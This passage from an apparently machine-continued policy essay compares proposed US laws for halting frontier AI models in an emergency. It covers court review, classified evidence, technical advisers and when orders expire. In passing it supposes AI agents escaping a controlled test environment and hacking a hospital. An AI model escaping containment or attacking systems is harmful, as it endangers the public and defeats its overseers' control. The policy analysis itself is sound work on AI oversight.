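The Kill Switch Act does cover small incidents, since a model can trigger it by pursuing a goal nobody intended, even if no one is hurt. But the Act excludes structured testing. Homeland Security could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents left the controlled environment. The developer would reply that such tests are meant to reveal escapes, but Homeland Security might still win.

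The company could also argue that the bill covers only systems it sells. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents are covered. However, the bill's text lets CISA redefine only the companies and systems, so Congress itself would have to remove the exclusion for testing.

The NSA would probably be the last to learn of the escape, perhaps months later, when the developer handed over its safety-test results before release. By then the engineers would have used the model to build part of its successor.

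### A judge before the order or after it

American law already uses both methods for dangerous workplaces. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the miners out at once, and the owner can then contest the order before an independent commission. A factory inspector who finds an imminent danger can only ask the employer to remove it and recommend that the Labor Department seek a court order. If a judge issues that order without hearing the employer, it can last at most five days.

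The mine rule saves time, which is crucial when gas is building up underground, but an inspector's mistake harms the owner until someone corrects it. Under the factory rule, the public remains at risk while officials find a judge.

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order against an AI company within hours, sometimes before the company has had a chance to respond. The government must swear to specific facts showing immediate and irreparable injury, and explain why the judge should not wait for the company's response. The order normally expires after 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period for good reason. The company can ask the judge to cancel the order after giving the government two days' notice.

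Judges have acted quickly on dangers much less familiar than a hacked hospital. In March 1979 the government asked Judge Robert Warren to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He granted a restraining order and later an injunction. He wrote that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the magazine's freedom to publish, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. He was comparing C with H, as the formula does, and the comparison favoured stopping the article even if the chance of disaster was small. Six months later other publications printed similar material and the government dropped the case. An order to halt a model could fail in the same way if its weights were already online.

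A judge who hears only one side may be a weak check. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance in national-security cases, usually hears only from the government. It rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. The court is less compliant than that figure suggests, because officials often revise applications after its staff or judges raise objections. In one three-month period in 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The judges had approved all four with no opposing party present to point out what was missing.

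The surveillance court has to exclude its target because a suspect who knew about the warrant would stop using the telephone. A developer finds out about a halt as soon as it begins, so its lawyers can appear the same day, in person or remotely. An AI court would therefore have much less reason to hear the government alone.

The FRONTIER Act gives the courts a late and limited role. A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary can choose an official to run the hearing, and the department must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means only enough information to support a reasonable belief.

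No court could review the provisional order until the Secretary made it final, except on constitutional grounds. If he let it lapse after 45 days, it seems no court could ever decide whether the evidence justified it. The halt in June lasted 18 days, so under this bill the Secretary could repeat it without defending his evidence to a judge.

A federal trial court in Washington could cancel a final order only if it was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under that test, a judge asks whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and gave a sensible explanation, not whether the judge would have made the same decision. Such limited review is reasonable when specialists have examined the case carefully, but less so when a political appointee has overruled them.

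Executive action is most valuable in the first few hours. A developer that agrees there is a danger will usually stop on its own, as OpenAI did in September. So officials mostly need an order when the company disputes the danger, which is when a neutral judge is useful. Congress could let the Secretary halt a model for 72 hours on his own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Federal surveillance law similarly lets the attorney general begin emergency surveillance but requires him to apply to the court within seven days.

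### Secret evidence and technical advisers

Some of the evidence against a model may be too dangerous to publish. If a model has designed a new pathogen, the best proof is the design. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary remove such material from the published version of an order, but it requires him to give the developer all the information he relied on and makes no exception for classified evidence. That is fair to the developer, which in this example already has the design. It works less well when the evidence comes from a spy who has seen a foreign government stealing the weights. The Secretary would then have to reveal the source to the developer or leave out his strongest evidence.

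The Constitution probably requires less than the bill does. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. For AI, Congress could require the government to show classified evidence to the developer's lawyers if they hold security clearances. *The Progressive*'s lawyers obtained clearances, but its editors refused to get them and could not read parts of the case against them.

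Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the party excluded from the hearing. Once they have seen the evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with that party. An advocate in an AI case would be at a serious disadvantage if they could not ask an engineer whether a test result is plausible. Developers already employ some people with security clearances, and it would be better to let a cleared engineer from the developer attend the closed hearing.

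Judges would need technical help of their own. Federal judges can appoint an expert, though they rarely do, and finding one takes time. Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has had a list of outside advisers cleared to see classified information, some of them experts in communications technology. A similar list for AI would let a judge get advice on the first day of a case. It would be hard to find people who understand frontier models and have no financial tie to a developer or its rivals. Academics and former government testers are the most likely candidates, and each should have to disclose any shares and recent consulting work.

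A permanent court for AI would go further. Germany's Federal Patent Court includes judges with degrees in science or engineering, who sit alongside lawyers and have an equal vote. But that court has a steady supply of patent cases, whereas an AI court might hear one emergency case in a year.

Specialist courts can also grow too close to the industry whose cases they hear. In 1910 Congress created a Commerce Court to review decisions about railroad rates. It soon gained a reputation for favouring the railroads, the Senate removed one of its judges for corrupt dealings, and Congress abolished it in 1913. Training a few ordinary judges in Washington and giving them advisers with security clearances would provide most of the expertise with less of that risk.

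### When an order should expire

The proposals differ on what happens if officials miss a deadline. MeriTalk reports that the developer can release the model if the NSA does not finish its review on time. If Homeland Security does not answer a company's petition within five days, the petition fails and the shutdown continues. The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order, so a company could wait indefinitely unless it won in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lapses unless the Secretary acts.

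Expiry is usually the better rule for an emergency order, because it puts the burden of extending a halt on the officials who imposed it. Shorter halts also need less proof under the threshold formula. If a needless 45-day halt costs $0.5 billion and the cost grows evenly over time, a three-day halt costs about $33 million. For a harm of $1 billion, the probability needed to justify a halt falls from 33% to about 3%. Officials could therefore halt a model for three days on fairly thin evidence, provided they use the time to get better evidence or the developer uses it to fix the fault. A halt of several months should require much stronger proof.

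An understaffed agency may miss a deadline, so the NSA's deadline is riskier than the FRONTIER Act's. The NSA would have to fully evaluate every covered model on time, whereas the Secretary would be handling one emergency and could renew his order for another 90 days. A judge could also briefly extend an order if the developer had caused the delay by withholding information.

An order should also be able to end early. The FRONTIER Act requires an order to state the conditions for its withdrawal. The Secretary must withdraw it once the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed, and must answer a withdrawal request within 14 days. In the hospital case, a sensible order might forbid further hacking tests until an outside engineer confirmed that the agents could no longer reach the internet. The developer could meet that condition in a week, and its engineers could keep using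 the model to write code if the model had no outside connection.
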